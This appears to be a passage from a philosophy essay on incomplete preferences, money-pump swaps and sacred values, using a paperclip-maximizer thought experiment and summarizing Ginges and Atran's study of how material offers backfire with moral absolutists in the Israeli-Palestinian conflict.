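Broome suggests that someone who chooses law over music has also rejected every worse musical career, including any that becomes available later. People may repudiate the earlier choice, and Broome doesn't think it irrational to end up worse off as a result. But he finds it puzzling to endorse the earlier choice and the later one at the same time. Chang similarly thinks that when two options are on a par, people can give themselves a new reason to stick with one by committing to it.

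The objection does show that an agent with incomplete preferences can't safely accept every swap that it doesn't consider worse. It has to remember what it gave up, or follow some other policy that prevents a series of swaps from leaving it worse off. The humans could keep a record and refuse the last swap because 2.9 billion people and one ocean is worse than what they started with. Whether they accept an offer would then depend on the swaps they had already made, which may look odd but doesn't conflict with anything they want.

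They could also act on a single exchange rate without believing it is the right one. Aumann looked for a utility function that agrees with all the preferences an agent has, and Dubra and colleagues prove that one exists under their conditions. An agent that always maximizes such a function never chooses an option when it prefers another available one. But the function also ranks options that the agent can't, so it doesn't fully describe the agent's preferences. The humans would seize if they acted as if *a* were 0.6 and hold back if they acted as if it were 0.4. Either policy would protect them from downhill swaps.

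Agreements carry the same danger. If the maximizer got an extra paperclip at each of the two swaps, each swap would count as a Pareto improvement, because the humans don't prefer what they had before it. Yet after both swaps the humans would be worse off than at the start. A safer rule for agents with incomplete preferences requires every party to like the new outcome at least as much as the old one. Under this rule, neither swap is an improvement, and neither is the move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation when seizing saves an ocean.

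### Offers that backfire

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, studied people who refuse to trade away something they value. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Everyone opposed compromise over the issues in the study, which included land, Jerusalem and the refugees' right to return to their former homes in Israel. Some also said that no benefit to their people could justify a trade. These moral absolutists, as Ginges and colleagues call them, made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees.

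Each participant responded to one of three hypothetical peace deals, chosen at random. One deal included only a painful compromise, another added a material benefit, and the third added a symbolic concession by the other side.

| | Compromise | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Settlers** | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up any claim to the right of return |
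| **Refugees** | Palestinians give up the right of return | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| **Students** | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

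These are half of the study's deals. In others, the material benefit was a life free of violence, or the symbolic concession was an apology.

Participants who weren't absolutists reacted to material benefits as an economist would expect, with less anger and less support for violent opposition, but absolutists became angrier and more supportive of violence. Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists, reducing the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust by nearly half and the odds that a settler would strongly support a violent response by three-quarters. Participants didn't seem to think the concessions made a deal more likely to succeed, so the change probably wasn't due to greater confidence in peace.

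None of the kinds of preference described so far explains why offering money made the deal worse. If people have no exchange rate between land and money, losing the land for money is still better than losing it for nothing. If land has strict priority over money, the two deals tie on land and the money should break the tie. An offer of money can make a deal worse only if it also takes something away.

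Raz's work suggests one possibility, through the example of being offered a large sum to leave one's spouse for a month. Most people would find the offer insulting, and he thinks this is partly because being a companion involves refusing to exchange companionship for money. He doesn't claim that companionship is worth more than money, so in his view someone who takes the money isn't making a mistake about value, but isn't capable of that kind of relationship. Chang objects that incommensurability then seems to depend on which social conventions a person has joined. That is a problem for a general theory of value, but it may describe the absolutists quite well.

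On this reading, an absolutist who accepts payment loses both the land and the standing of someone who would never sell it. With a symbolic concession, the other side makes a similar sacrifice instead of offering a price. The payoffs would have to include these differences, because a table that listed only land and money would predict the wrong reaction. Side payments usually make agreements easier to reach, but they could make this kind harder.

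Two interviews that Ginges and colleagues quote fit this interpretation. A Hamas spokesman said Israel should apologize for what happened to Palestinians in 1948, and that negotiations over the right of return could follow. A retired Israeli general said Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt Hamas had recognized its right to exist as a Jewish state. Both treated recognition as a condition for bargaining, so they may have been open to some compromise over their sacred values.

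Earlier laboratory studies, mostly of North American students, found that people were outraged by offers to trade sacred values for money but gave up their commitments fairly easily. Some researchers concluded that such values were only "pseudosacred". The newer results are more informative about real conflicts because the participants had far more at stake. But the deals were still hypothetical, and participants only reported their feelings and expectations.

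Scott Atran, one of the researchers, later reported that studies of Palestinians, Israelis, Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians had found that material offers could backfire. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes him as saying the effect appeared for religious issues, such as Shariah law, and for issues that weren't originally religious, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. These studies extend the finding to other countries and disputes, but they aren't independent replications, because Atran ran them with Ginges and Douglas Medin, who had also worked on the original experiments.
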